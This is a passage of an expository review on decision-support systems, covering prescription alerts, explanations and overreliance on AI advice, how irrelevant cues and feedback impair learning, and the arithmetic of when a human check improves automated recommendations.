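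The trial is good evidence for a system with only high-risk alerts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing lower-risk alerts. Only five of the nine units had interaction alerts beforehand. In the other four, the change introduced relevant alerts, and this could account for some of the reduction.

Hospitals can start by removing administrative alerts, because it is harder to decide which alerts about real risks to remove. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports a survey at a hospital where physicians particularly disliked a message that pharmacists would not check prescriptions after a certain hour, and another warning that prescriptions for seven or more drugs would reduce the hospital's reimbursement. After the survey, the hospital removed two kinds of alert that it considered unimportant for safety.

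Some developers instead use machine learning to suppress the alerts that a particular prescriber usually overrides. If the program treats every override as a sign that the alert was irrelevant, it could hide relevant alerts from doctors who habitually dismiss them. To avoid this, developers would need an independent judgment of relevance, such as the one the German pharmacists gave.

### Explanations without reasons

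Harada and colleagues suggested that an AI should show how it reached each diagnosis, so that a physician could reject any that were based only on nonspecific symptoms. This would work only if users consider what an explanation contains. In a social psychology experiment, people were more willing to let someone use a copying machine when the person added that they had to make copies, which gave no real reason for the request. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) compares this with a study of a recommender system, in which uninformative explanations increased users' trust nearly as much as real ones.

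Greater trust is influence, and whether it does harm depends on how good the advice is. Suppose an empty explanation makes users adopt the AI's answer in an extra share *r* of the cases where they disagree with it, whether the AI is right or wrong. They gain when the AI is right and they are wrong, and lose in the opposite case. The overall effect is

change in accuracy = *r* × (AI's accuracy − user's accuracy)

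In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), the AI was right 75% of the time and people alone were right 63% of the time. If an empty explanation raised *r* by 20 percentage points, these people's accuracy would rise by 2.4 points, but the accuracy of experts who were right 85% of the time on their own would fall by 2 points. An explanation that helped users tell good advice from bad would leave both groups more accurate than an empty one would, because it would increase switching mainly when the AI was right.

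The explanations in that experiment did not help people tell good advice from bad or improve their accuracy. Explanations did improve people's decisions in an earlier study by Lai and Tan, but there they made people more willing to accept the AI's predictions, whether correct or not. This helped because the AI was much more accurate than the people were, as the formula predicts.

Long explanations carry a similar risk. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reviews evidence that people tend to believe a plausible prose explanation without checking its accuracy or logic. It proposes giving supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, because distrustful users are more likely to read them critically. Users also need some knowledge of the subject to benefit from an explanation. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites work in which no kind of explanation affected the performance of people who knew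 little about the task.

Two results from 2026 are consistent with the idea that people check advice when they are able and inclined to. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) studied counterfactual explanations, which describe how the input would have to differ for the AI to give another answer. People relied on the AI significantly more than a group without explanations when the explanation gave a range of values, but not when it gave a single value. When the researchers hid key facts about the case, this difference disappeared and people in every group followed the AI most of the time, perhaps because they felt they had no basis for disagreeing with it.

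In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people judged factual claims with the help of an AI that offered an explanation and the underlying evidence. Those who trusted the AI more used its explanations more often, though trust accounted for only about 7% of the variation in how often they did so. People who used the evidence tended to trust the AI less, and one participant reported checking the AI's claims because they did not trust it. These are correlations, but they suggest that explanations may mostly be used by people who already believe the advice, while sceptics use the evidence.

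Explanations can still reduce reliance on wrong advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies with results in both directions. Explanations may work better when a task is difficult or the reward is high, because the user then has more to gain from reading them.

### When extra information helps

Explanations usually come with a recommendation, so it is hard to tell which of the two affects the user. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 142 students that separated their effects. In each of 120 trials, a student chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. A map also showed four conditions, such as traffic, but only those on a vehicle's path were relevant.

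One group had to work out the effects of these conditions from the map. A second group also saw a graph of each vehicle's scores after the system had adjusted them for the relevant conditions, and a third saw how the system had calculated the scores. Students with the graph had less sorting to do themselves, but the system sometimes overlooked a relevant condition or miscalculated its effect. Every student did half of the trials with a recommendation and half without.

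Recommendations made the students faster and more accurate, but worse at telling whether the system's information was correct. The additional information made them faster and more trusting and reduced their workload, but it significantly improved their choices only when they also had a recommendation. Without recommendations, therefore, the students examined the information more carefully but did not make better decisions.

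This is evidence for giving users both, at least when the system is usually right. But someone whose job is to find the system's errors needs the ability that recommendations weakened. Gegoff and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which more transparency made people more inclined to agree with a system, and sometimes less likely to reject its wrong advice. Detail meant to expose mistakes can therefore make them harder to notice.

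Mastrianni and colleagues found a similar pattern among 35 clinicians who treated simulated injured children under time pressure. The clinicians made more correct decisions with an AI's summary of the patient's data and its recommendations than with no AI, although some of the recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions. But decisions with the summary alone and with the summary plus recommendations did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that the recommendations caused the improvement.

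Accurate information can make decisions worse if the user already knows enough. In *How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020), 1,718 people advised a new student on how to avoid gaining weight. Without extra information, 88.8% chose the intended answer, a healthy diet. This fell to 82.7% among those given a correct text about what affects body weight, and to 80.1% among those given a diagram of it. The information was relevant, but most people didn't need it, and it may have drawn their attention to less effective options such as a weekly walk.

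In a second experiment, on managing diabetes, the same kind of information helped people with no experience of the disease but hurt those with experience. In a third, it made inexperienced people more confident and experienced people less confident. Inexperienced users therefore seem to gain most from both long diagnosis lists and added explanations, though they also adopt more of the irrelevant entries on a list.

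Clinicians' accounts are similar. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), 25 intensive care physicians thought aloud as they used eight kinds of AI information to treat complex cases of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They valued information that added to what they knew and suited the decision they were making. Sivaraman and colleagues also cite a common complaint that AI systems add to staff's work by flagging irrelevant patients or patients the staff are already watching.

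## How irrelevant feedback impairs learning

People who repeatedly make the same kind of decision learn from the results which information to rely on. Two kinds of irrelevant information can interfere with this learning. An irrelevant cue appears before the judgment and does not predict the truth, like the cancelled holiday in the audit file. Irrelevant feedback comes after the judgment and does not depend on whether the judgment was right. For example, an auditor might rate a client's risk of fraud and later hear that the client has renewed its contract. The renewal is unrelated to the accuracy of the rating, but the auditor may still take it as a sign of good work.

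Irrelevant cues slow learning, and some of the effect remains after hundreds of cases. There is also good evidence that people credit rewards to things that did not cause them. But no experiment seems to have compared people given only relevant feedback with people given a mix of relevant and irrelevant feedback, then tested both groups without feedback.

### How people learn which cues matter

Psychologists study this kind of learning with long series of similar cases. Edgell, Neace and colleagues describe a typical experiment in *Salience in Learning in a Probabilistic Environment*. A student plays a doctor and sees a patient's results on three medical tests, shown as a figure that is a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The student says whether the patient has disease X or disease O, and then the correct answer appears on the screen. This continues for 400 patients.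 A result on a relevant test goes with one disease 70% of the time and with the other 30%, while a result on an irrelevant test goes with each disease half the time. Nobody tells the student which tests are relevant.

People usually learn the rough order of the cues' importance. Holzworth (1999), in *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies*, summarizes a 1965 experiment by Peterson, Hammond and Summers in which 57 people predicted 200 outcomes from three cues. The best weights for the cues were 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and the participants' weights averaged about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21. They relied too little on the best cue and too much on the weakest, but their predictions still had a correlation of 0.73 with the actual outcomes, compared with a possible maximum of 0.83.

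Unlearning a cue can take longer than learning it. In another experiment by the same researchers, 29 nurses judged 100 cases in which one cue deserved two-thirds of the weight, another one-third and the last none. The first and last cues then swapped weights for 100 more cases. The nurses ranked the cues correctly within the first 20 cases, but after the swap they did not do so until the third set of 20.

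A simple model of such learning adjusts the weight of each cue after every case:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × cue × (outcome − prediction)

The prediction is the sum of the cues, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose a relevant and an irrelevant cue can each be +1 or −1, both weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. In the first case, both cues and the outcome are +1. The prediction is 0, so the error is 1 and both weights rise to 0.1. In the second case, the relevant cue and the outcome are again +1, but the irrelevant cue is −1. The prediction is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so the error is again 1. The relevant cue's weight rises to 0.2, and the irrelevant cue's weight falls back to 0.

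The irrelevant cue got credit in the first case only because it happened to be present. Over many cases, the increases and decreases in its weight roughly cancel out. But in an unpredictable task even a good prediction is often wrong, and every error changes the weight a little, so it keeps fluctuating around zero.

### Practice with irrelevant cues

In *Multiple-cue probability learning with irrelevant cues*, Castellan (1973) varied the number of irrelevant cues shown with one relevant cue. Each of the 595 participants made 400 predictions. Irrelevant cues lowered performance, and the effect shrank with practice but did not disappear. The loss was greatest when the relevant cue was moderately reliable, probably because a very reliable cue is easy to find and a nearly useless one leaves little accuracy to lose.

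Researchers disagree about why irrelevant cues do harm. In six experiments, reported in *Irrelevant Information in Probabilistic Categorization*, Edgell et al. (1996) found that an irrelevant cue reduced people's use of both relevant cues and relevant patterns, which are combinations of cues that predict the outcome. But adding a second relevant cue reduced the use of the first even more. Edgell et al. concluded that irrelevant cues do harm by making the task more complex, and that their irrelevance does no further harm. The distinction still matters to designers, because only a relevant cue adds information that can make up for the extra complexity.

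A related dispute concerns irrelevant cues that stand out, such as a bright colour on a screen. If cues compete for attention, a striking irrelevant cue should do more damage than a dull one. The 1996 experiments found no significant difference, which supports another explanation based on memory. Suppose a symptom goes with a disease 70% of the time, but the learner misremembers the symptom in 20% of cases. The symptom will then seem to go with the disease

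0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%

of the time. A dull relevant cue therefore seems less useful than it is. An irrelevant cue seems to go with the disease 50% of the time however badly people remember it, so making it more striking changes nothing. However, Kruschke and Johansen (1999) did find that striking irrelevant cues did more harm, in a task with words as cues, and argued that the 1996 experiments were too small to detect the effect.

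Arbitrary labels can also affect what people learn. In one experiment by Edgell and colleagues, circles more often meant disease O, and in another they more often meant disease X. The experiments were otherwise almost identical, and shape was equally informative in both. The correct weight for shape was 0.2. Students gave it an average weight of 0.153 or 0.132 in the first experiment, depending on which other cue was relevant, but only 0.041 or 0.027 in the second, probably because a circle looks like the letter O. Feedback on 400 cases did not correct this, so designers can't count on practice to overcome a misleading resemblance between a symbol and the name of a diagnosis.

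These experiments measured learning while the feedback continued. Holzworth lists a 1973 experiment by Bauer that also tested people after the feedback stopped. Forty-eight students practised with two cues, then made predictions without feedback, either immediately or a week later. In the same year, Brehmer and Lindberg found that people who had learned to use a single cue had not forgotten it after a week. Their experiment did not include an irrelevant cue, but if wrong weights last as long as correct ones, a user could carry them into later work done without the system.

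### Credit for the wrong feature

People can learn the wrong thing from good feedback. Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues tested this in four preregistered experiments with 1,176 people in total (*Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, 2026). In the basic task, participants chose one of two coloured shapes and then saw either a gold coin, worth money, or a black coin, worth nothing. The shape's colour determined the chance of a gold coin, and this chance drifted over time. The computer placed the shapes on the left or right at random. Participants read instructions explaining that position was irrelevant, and they had to answer every question on a quiz correctly before starting.

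Participants learned from position even though only colour was relevant. Ben-Artzi and colleagues looked at cases where the next choice involved two different colours, so the last coin should have had no influence. In the first experiment, participants were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the same side again after a gold coin than after a black one. Neither presenting the task as a story about a wizard who buys coloured leaves nor practising on three consecutive days removed the effect. In other experiments, people learned from colour when only position was relevant.

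The researchers modelled a choice as a mixture of two learned values:

value of an option = λ × value of its colour + (1 − λ) × value of its position

A person who ignored position would have a λ of 1. Suppose instead that λ is 0.7 and the person has learned a value of 0.6 for red and 0.5 for blue, so red is the better choice. Red appears on the left, where recent choices have earned little (0.3), and blue on the right, where they have earned more (0.6). The person then values red at 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51 and blue at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and so chooses blue.

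This is evidence of impairment because the task had a better option and position could not help anyone find it. Participants who learned more from position were less accurate and earned smaller bonuses. However, the effect on any single choice was small, and people mostly followed colour.

Ben-Artzi and colleagues found that people with a higher working memory capacity, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, learned less from irrelevant features. *Working memory capacity estimates moderate value learning for outcome-irrelevant features* reports a similar relationship in a task where people chose cards by pressing keys, and rewards made them more likely to press the same key again. If the relationship is causal, users who have a lot else to keep in mind may be especially likely to learn from irrelevant features of a screen, such as the position of a recommendation that worked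 out well.

### Rewards and results unrelated to the choice

In those experiments the coin was relevant feedback on the colour, but people also credited it to something irrelevant. Jocham, Brodersen and colleagues (2016), in *Reward-Guided Learning with and without Causal Attribution*, gave people some rewards that were unrelated to any choice. Shapes moved across a screen one at a time, and participants could select one for a small cost. A successful choice brought a reward exactly three seconds later. Other rewards arrived at random, at about the same rate. The two kinds had different colours, and participants were told to ignore the random ones.

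The 30 participants mostly learned correctly. A reward made them much more likely to select the shape they had chosen about three seconds earlier, even though they had often chosen another shape since. But it also made them more likely to select a shape they had chosen less than 1.5 seconds before the reward, although they knew that a choice that recent could not have caused it. When more random rewards had arrived recently, participants selected every shape more often. Each selection cost something, so irrelevant rewards encouraged people to spend more. Because every participant received both kinds of reward, the experiment can't show how much better they would have learned from the relevant rewards alone.

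The results of options that a person did not choose can also influence later decisions. Suppose an investor buys one fund, and the software keeps displaying the returns of another that the investor considered. Earlier research had shown that people come to prefer an option if its results are prominent while they learn. In two experiments, reported in *Violations of economic rationality due to irrelevant information during learning*, Spektor and Seidler (2022) found that past outcomes of options people had not chosen changed their preferences as much as new and relevant results did, even though these outcomes contained no relevant information. But people ignored the outcomes of options they could not have chosen.

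The past outcomes were irrelevant in that they were redundant, though they may have usefully reminded participants who had forgotten them. The experiments also measured preferences, so they are better evidence of influence than of harm. For designers, the limit on the effect suggests that merely displaying a number is not enough to change what people learn. The numbers that influenced people belonged to options they could have taken, and position in the coin task was likewise a feature of a possible choice. Irrelevant feedback may therefore do most harm when users can easily connect it with something they did or might have done. Such a connection isn't always necessary, though, since Jocham's random rewards led people to select more shapes in general.

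### When relevant and irrelevant feedback arrive together

Simple arithmetic shows how a mixture could slow learning even if people treat all feedback alike and never form a mistaken theory. Suppose a symptom goes with a disease 70% of the time, but half the messages that a trainee takes as diagnoses are unrelated to the patient and name the disease half the time. In the feedback the symptom will seem to go with the disease

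0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 60%

of the time. The symptom's advantage over chance has fallen from 20 percentage points to 10. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases, so the trainee needs about four times as many cases to detect the pattern with the same confidence.

Irrelevant feedback does more harm when it follows a pattern of its own, because more of it makes the problem worse. If clients are more likely to renew their contracts after a low fraud rating, an auditor who treats renewals as a sign of success will gradually learn to give low ratings. More generally, Larrick and Feiler state in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience produces expertise only if it includes immediate and accurate feedback about how things are related.

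The closest experimental evidence on mixtures comes from studies of faulty feedback. Connolly and Miklausich (1973), whose work Holzworth summarizes, added three levels of error to the answers that people saw in two judgment tasks. More error led to worse performance, mainly because people applied their own rules less consistently. Some evidence also suggested that what people learned was more stable when the feedback was more accurate. But people may find accurate feedback about the wrong question easier to recognize and ignore than this kind of error.

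*The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* (Castellan, 1972) had a design that could have tested a mixture directly. In the study, 972 students used the shape of a figure and the direction of its bars to predict whether an arrow would point left or right. The shape was irrelevant in one task, and both cues were relevant in the other. Some students saw only the correct answer after each of 300 predictions, while others also received a message every 10 or 20 trials. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last 100 trials, averaged over three versions of each message.

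| Message added to the correct answers | One cue irrelevant | Both cues relevant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 71.1 |
| Percentage of correct predictions | 74.4 | 70.6 |
| How useful each cue had been | 74.4 | 69.0 |
| How much the student had relied on each cue | 73.8 | 70.4 |
| Both usefulness and reliance | 72.2 | 68.6 |

The type of message made no systematic difference to accuracy. The experiment shows that adding relevant feedback doesn't always help, but it doesn't measure the harm of irrelevant feedback, because all the messages were relevant. Students who always followed the direction of the bars would have been right about 82% of the time in the first task.

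Messages based on only the last 20 trials could also mislead, because they would often have shown a weight of about 0.2 for the irrelevant shape by chance alone. Castellan suggests that this variability may explain why short-term messages tended to be less effective, and recommends reminding people when a cue is irrelevant. In the first task, short-term messages about the cues' usefulness did help students early on, but the advantage disappeared by the end.

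By the last 100 trials, the shape had almost no effect on the average predictions of students who received no messages. When the bars pointed to one answer, for example, students gave that answer 88.6% of the time with one shape and 89.2% with the other. Individual students may still have used the shape, because if some thought that squares meant left and others thought that they meant right, their errors would cancel out in the average.

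Irrelevant details in teaching material are a more distant comparison. Washington State University's *Seductive details inhibit learning* (2020) describes an analysis by Sundar and Adesope, which found that interesting but irrelevant details, such as jokes and pictures, impair learning. The harm was greater when the detail was beside a relevant diagram or stayed on the screen. The simplest explanation is that students spend time trying to understand the detail. The same could happen with a feedback screen that surrounds the correct diagnosis with decorative or unrelated statistics.

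### Training soil judges to ignore moisture

Since practice alone does not eliminate the influence of irrelevant cues, researchers have tried teaching people to ignore them. In *Reducing the influence of irrelevant information on experienced decision makers*, Gaeth and Shanteau (1984) studied 12 experienced student soil judges. A first test showed that irrelevant information such as moisture influenced their judgments of soil texture. A lecture on the problem helped very little, but the interactive training with practice that followed significantly reduced this influence and made their judgments more accurate.

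The improvement in accuracy matters because training judges to ignore moisture could also have made them ignore something useful. When Gaeth and Shanteau retested five of the judges more than a year later, the training still seemed to have an effect. This is some of the best evidence that people can learn to ignore a cue and keep ignoring it after training ends.

The study was very small. All the judges had the lecture first, so the interactive training may have worked partly because of what they had already heard. Some of the improvement could also have come from practice, since there was no group that only repeated the tests. But the result fits Kemmelmeier's finding that an instruction alone did not reduce dilution. Explaining the problem seems to help less than letting people work through cases where they can see their own mistakes.

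### Showing people the weights

Outcome feedback gives the correct answer but not the reason for it. In an unpredictable task, this can mislead someone who is reasoning well. For example, a doctor may rely on a symptom that gives the right diagnosis 70% of the time, then abandon this good rule after a few wrong diagnoses. Durbin recounts earlier findings that outcome feedback in such tasks made people less consistent and therefore less accurate. Cognitive feedback might avoid this problem because it shows which cues matter or how the person has been using them.

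Durbin tested this with 60 students at the US Naval Postgraduate School, all of whom had management experience. They rated job applicants from 1 to 9 and tried to match the ratings of a hypothetical committee. For each applicant, they saw scores for relevant experience, general ability and an interview. They first practised on about 70 applicants for whom all three scores counted equally. In each of the three main rounds, the committee ignored one score and gave the other two equal weight. The ignored score changed from round to round.

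Everyone could ask for the committee's ratings. Half the participants could also see bar graphs of the weights they and the committee had given each score, as well as the ratings they would have given if they had followed their own rule perfectly. The table shows two lens-model measures, achievement (the correlation with the committee's ratings) and consistency, averaged for the last round.

| Task and feedback | Achievement | Consistency |
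|---|---|---|
| More predictable, cognitive feedback | 0.864 | 0.944 |
| More predictable, outcome feedback only | 0.709 | 0.866 |
| Less predictable, cognitive feedback | 0.609 | 0.923 |
| Less predictable, outcome feedback only | 0.457 | 0.840 |

Achievement was higher with cognitive feedback in both tasks, and the differences among the four groups were statistically significant over the three rounds. In the last round, achievement was 22% higher in the more predictable task and 33% higher in the less predictable one. Consistency was about 9% higher in the more predictable task and 10% higher in the less predictable one. Durbin also measured matching, the agreement between a person's weights and the committee's. In the last round of the less predictable task, matching averaged 0.870 with cognitive feedback and 0.793 without it, a difference of about 10%. In the more predictable task, matching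 did not differ significantly between the two kinds of feedback. Cognitive feedback therefore seems to have helped people apply their weights more consistently in both tasks, and choose better weights at least in the less predictable one.

However, the comparison favoured cognitive feedback. The committee's bar graph revealed which score to ignore, so participants did not have to discover it. They could also revise their ratings of applicants after looking at the graphs, but not after asking for the committee's ratings of those applicants. Participants' scores did not change significantly from round to round, so there is no sign that practice with the graphs made people better at finding the next irrelevant score.

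Every main round included an irrelevant score, so the experiment tests a remedy without measuring how much harm the score does. The practice applicants had no irrelevant score, but participants saw them one at a time and under different rules, so they can't serve as a comparison. Durbin also didn't test anyone on new applicants after removing the feedback, so the results show that people can use cognitive feedback while they have it, but not that they learn a skill they can use without it.

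Kishore Sengupta, who supervised Durbin's thesis, later published *Cognitive feedback in environments characterized by irrelevant information* (1995). In that study, people with cognitive feedback identified irrelevant information significantly better than people with outcome feedback alone, and they were more accurate and more consistent. The finding about identification goes further than Durbin's results, because people can judge accurately without knowing which cue is worthless. The two projects were closely connected, so they provide less independent support for each other than work by separate teams would.

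Older experiments had similar results. Holzworth describes one from 1965 in which Todd and Hammond asked 72 students to estimate a number from three features of a drawing. Students did better when they could compare how they used each feature with how useful it actually was than when they saw only the correct numbers. Giving them both kinds of feedback worked no better than the comparison alone.

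Castellan's messages contained similar information but did not raise accuracy. A likely reason is that they were harder to use. A message that gave the bars' direction a weight of 0.6 did not show whether vertical bars meant left or right. Durbin's participants, by contrast, could assume that a better interview score should raise an applicant's rating. A system that identifies a test as important should therefore also show doctors which diagnosis each result supports.

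### What advice teaches the user

Advice can affect learning even when all of it is relevant. Gardner and Berry (1995), in *The effect of different forms of advice*, had people perform a simulated intensive-care task with advice from a computer. In the first of three experiments, some people could ask for advice and others had to receive it. Both groups performed better with the advice, and also later without it. Compulsory advice had no extra benefit. Among people who could choose, those who followed the advice more closely tended to do better afterwards.

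The second experiment added explanations for one group and made the advice less specific for another. Both groups controlled the system as well as the groups in the first experiment. People who received explanations scored higher on a written test, so they had gained more knowledge they could put into words, but they were no better at the task. In the third experiment, the people who used advice most tended to perform either better or worse than moderate users, so heavy use of advice is a poor sign of how much someone is learning.

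Murphy randomly assigned 67 accounting students to do learning exercises with an expert system that explained its conclusions, an expert system that did not, or a non-automated practice aid. Both groups with an expert system did worse on a later test of knowledge than the group with the non-automated aid. On a decision case, students with the non-automated aid also did significantly better than those whose expert system gave explanations. The groups did not differ significantly on a third task, which required reasoning by analogy.

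This seems to conflict with Dorr, Eining and Groff's finding that students learned more about internal controls from an expert system than from a checklist. The studies used different aids and tests, and the result may depend on how much of the reasoning the student still has to do. Someone controlling a simulated patient sees what happens after each action, with or without advice, while a student who answers an expert system's questions can finish an exercise without working out the conclusion.

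None of these experiments added irrelevant advice, so they show only that advice without it can already raise or lower what people learn.

Language models can now give feedback while people search for information as well as after they decide. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, tested such an assistant in two experiments with 54 people each. Participants uncovered facts about two options one at a time, took notes, and could ask a language model to summarize the notes. They chose more accurately and felt more confident with the assistant than without it, especially when useful facts appeared in an unpredictable order. Because the model summarized just these notes, an irrelevant fact would normally reach the summary only if the participant had thought it worth writing down. Quan and Chin did not test whether people later searched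 better on their own.

Advice that relies on an irrelevant cue could also teach the user to rely on that cue. Experiments with pairs of people provide evidence of this. Holzworth summarizes a 1973 experiment in which Brehmer had 48 pairs of students make predictions together. When one student started out using only the valid cue and the other used an invalid one, the first began to use the invalid cue too. In a related experiment with 54 pairs, students seemed to give too much weight to what their partner told them and too little to the feedback from the task. If people learn from a computer's advice in the same way, long practice with a system could make them less able to notice its mistakes, because they would have started to make the same ones.

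## When a human check improves automated advice

Many organisations have a person check a system's advice before anyone acts on it. The check makes decisions more accurate only if the person corrects more mistakes than they add. This is hard when the system is accurate, because most of the recommendations the person could reject are correct.

### The condition for a useful check

Let the system be right with probability *p*. The user accepts correct advice with probability *a* and rejects wrong advice with probability *r*. After rejecting wrong advice, the user finds the right answer with probability *q*. If rejecting correct advice always leads to a wrong answer, the user and the system together are right with probability

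*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *q*

The system alone has an accuracy of *p*, so the check helps only if

(1 − *p*) × *r* × *q* > *p* × (1 − *a*)

Suppose a diagnostic system is right for 90% of patients. A doctor who checks it rejects half of its wrong diagnoses and finds the right diagnosis in 60% of those cases. Out of 1,000 patients, the system is wrong about 100. The doctor rejects 50 of these wrong diagnoses and corrects 30 of those 50. The check therefore helps only if the doctor rejects fewer than 30 of the 900 correct diagnoses, or 1 in 30. The table shows how this limit changes with the system's accuracy.

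| System's accuracy | Mistakes corrected per 1,000 patients | Share of correct diagnoses at which the check stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90 | 1 in 8 |
| 80% | 60 | 1 in 13 |
| 90% | 30 | 1 in 30 |
| 95% | 15 | 1 in 63 |
| 99% | 3 | 1 in 330 |

The real limits for the best systems may be stricter, since their few remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot. The limits are looser for yes-or-no decisions, because rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. In that case *q* is 1, and the limit for the 90% system is 1 in 18.

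A check can also be worthwhile when it lowers accuracy, if some errors are more serious than others. Suppose correcting a wrong diagnosis prevents ten times as much harm as rejecting a correct one causes. The doctor could then reject up to 1 in 3 correct diagnoses before the check did more harm than good.

Whether a human check helps also depends on the user's own accuracy. In the drone experiment, participants' final decisions were right about 63% of the time, which was better than the robot's 50% but worse than the 72% they had achieved before receiving its advice.

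### How irrelevant information weakens the check

If the doctor in the example rejects 2% of the system's correct diagnoses, 912 of the 1,000 patients get the right diagnosis, 12 more than with the system alone. Irrelevant information can turn this gain into a loss by lowering either *a* or *r*.

Irrelevant information lowers *a* when it makes the user doubt good advice. A doctor may reject a correct diagnosis because a meaningless detail in the file doesn't fit it. As with alerts, the doctor may also dismiss relevant advice out of habit because so much of the other advice didn't apply. If the doctor rejects 5% of correct diagnoses instead of 2%, the number of patients with the right diagnosis falls to 885.

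Irrelevant information can lower *r*, the share of wrong advice that the person rejects. An empty explanation can make wrong advice more convincing, and irrelevant facts can dilute the evidence against it, as when they lowered the fraud ratings given by Wood's checklist users. An auditor affected in this way would have less reason to object if a system wrongly rated a client as low-risk. If the doctor rejects only 20% of wrong diagnoses instead of 50%, the number of correct diagnoses falls from 912 to 894.

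Irrelevant context can also make the system itself less accurate, which may make the check look better. Suppose the system's accuracy falls to 80% and the doctor still rejects 5% of correct diagnoses and half of the wrong ones. Together they diagnose 820 of 1,000 patients correctly, so the check now adds 20 correct diagnoses to what the system would achieve alone. But that is still 65 fewer than they got together when the system was right 90% of the time. If the doctor has also read the remark that misled the system, they may be less likely to notice the mistake.

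### When to ignore a decision aid

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, a paper they wrote in the late 1980s, did a similar calculation. In their example, the aid is right 70% of the time and the user alone 60%. The user considers each recommendation, accepts half of them, and solves the other problems alone. Considering the advice takes time, so the user gets only 40% of those problems right. If the user accepts correct and wrong advice equally often, their joint accuracy is

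0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 55%

The user would do better to follow the aid every time or to ignore it. Lehner and colleagues then varied how well the user could tell when to rely on the aid.

| How the user treats the advice | Aid alone | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts half of it, correct or not | 70% | 55% |
| Accepts 70% of correct and 30% of wrong advice | 70% | 66% |
| Accepts 90% of correct and 10% of wrong advice | 55% | 68% |
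| Uses the aid only when expecting to fail alone, and predicts this correctly 70% of the time | 70% | 74% |

A user with moderate discrimination does better than they would alone but worse than the aid. A very discriminating user can do better than both the aid and their own unaided work, even when the aid is less accurate than they are. In the last row, the user never evaluates the advice, and knowing when they need help is enough. This result assumes that deciding whether to consult the aid takes no time.

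Lehner and colleagues also allowed for users who reject correct advice and then find the right answer anyway. If this happens with probability *q*′, the condition becomes

(1 − *p*) × *r* × *q* > *p* × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *q*′)

For the doctor, a *q*′ of 0.6 would relax the limit from 1 in 30 to 1 in 12. That value is probably too high, because someone who has just judged a diagnosis to be wrong is unlikely to come back to it. A *q*′ of 0.6 is more plausible for a user who sets the advice aside without judging it.

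The user and the aid may also make the same mistakes. If the aid solves every problem that the user can solve, the user has no better answer when the aid is wrong, so *q* is zero. For a user who accepts 70% of correct and 30% of wrong advice and stays 60% accurate after rejecting it, joint accuracy is then 67%, compared with 74% if the user's mistakes were independent of the aid's. Lehner and colleagues report a much smaller effect, but they compared this user with one whose accuracy had dropped to 40%. They concluded that designers may be wrong to make aids imitate human experts.

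### Telling good advice from bad, and being ready to reject it

Woods describes the user of an expert system as a filter for the machine's poor solutions. The filter's effectiveness depends on how well the user can tell correct solutions from wrong ones and how much evidence the user needs before rejecting a solution. A warning to be more suspicious may change only how much evidence the user needs.

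Signal detection theory, which Woods suggests for this problem, separates the two. Suppose the user's doubt about a recommendation is normally distributed and averages two standard deviations higher for wrong recommendations than for correct ones. The user rejects every recommendation whose doubt exceeds a cutoff. The table applies this to the system that is right 90% of the time, with *q* still at 0.6, and gives the cutoff in standard deviations above the average doubt for correct recommendations.

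| Cutoff | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 80.8% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 7% | 88.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 91.0% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.1% | 90.8% |

In every row, the user is equally good at telling correct advice from wrong advice. With the lowest cutoff, the user catches the most mistakes but has the worst results, so an organisation that counted only the mistakes its staff caught would reward those who performed worst overall.

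Irrelevant facts can affect either quality. If they randomly make some recommendations look more doubtful and others less, the user becomes worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Suppose they double the variance of the user's impressions while the cutoff stays at 2. The user still rejects half of the wrong advice but now rejects 8% of the correct advice, and joint accuracy falls from 91% to 86%. A friendly tone or an empty explanation may instead make all advice look less doubtful, which has the same effect as raising the cutoff. This would help a user who is too suspicious of a good system but harm a user of a poor one.

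Woods also doubted that users are free in practice to reject advice. They are responsible for the outcome, but their only practical options are to accept the machine's solution or override it. If the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them, they may accept everything, while others may find reasons to reject everything. For a user who accepts everything, *a* is 1 and *r* is 0, so joint accuracy equals *p* and the check contributes nothing.

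Users could solve each problem themselves and compare their answers with the machine's. Woods pointed out that the person then duplicates the machine, and that the combination might be more reliable if the person contributed something different. Woods preferred that users weigh the machine's output as evidence rather than accept or reject it as a solution.

### Adjusting only for what the model lacks

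People often have information that a model does not use. Suppose a program forecasts sales of 1,000 units from the price and the advertising budget, and the manager knows that a competitor has just closed, which should add another 100. The manager should forecast 1,100. A manager who also adds 50 because the advertising budget is large counts the advertising twice.

In *The division of labor between human and computer*, Jones and Brown (2002) tested whether people rely on a model for the information it includes, think about the information it lacks, and adjust its advice for what it lacks. Participants who knew enough to use this strategy were no more likely to do so than those who didn't. Some ignored the advice, and others spent their effort evaluating it.

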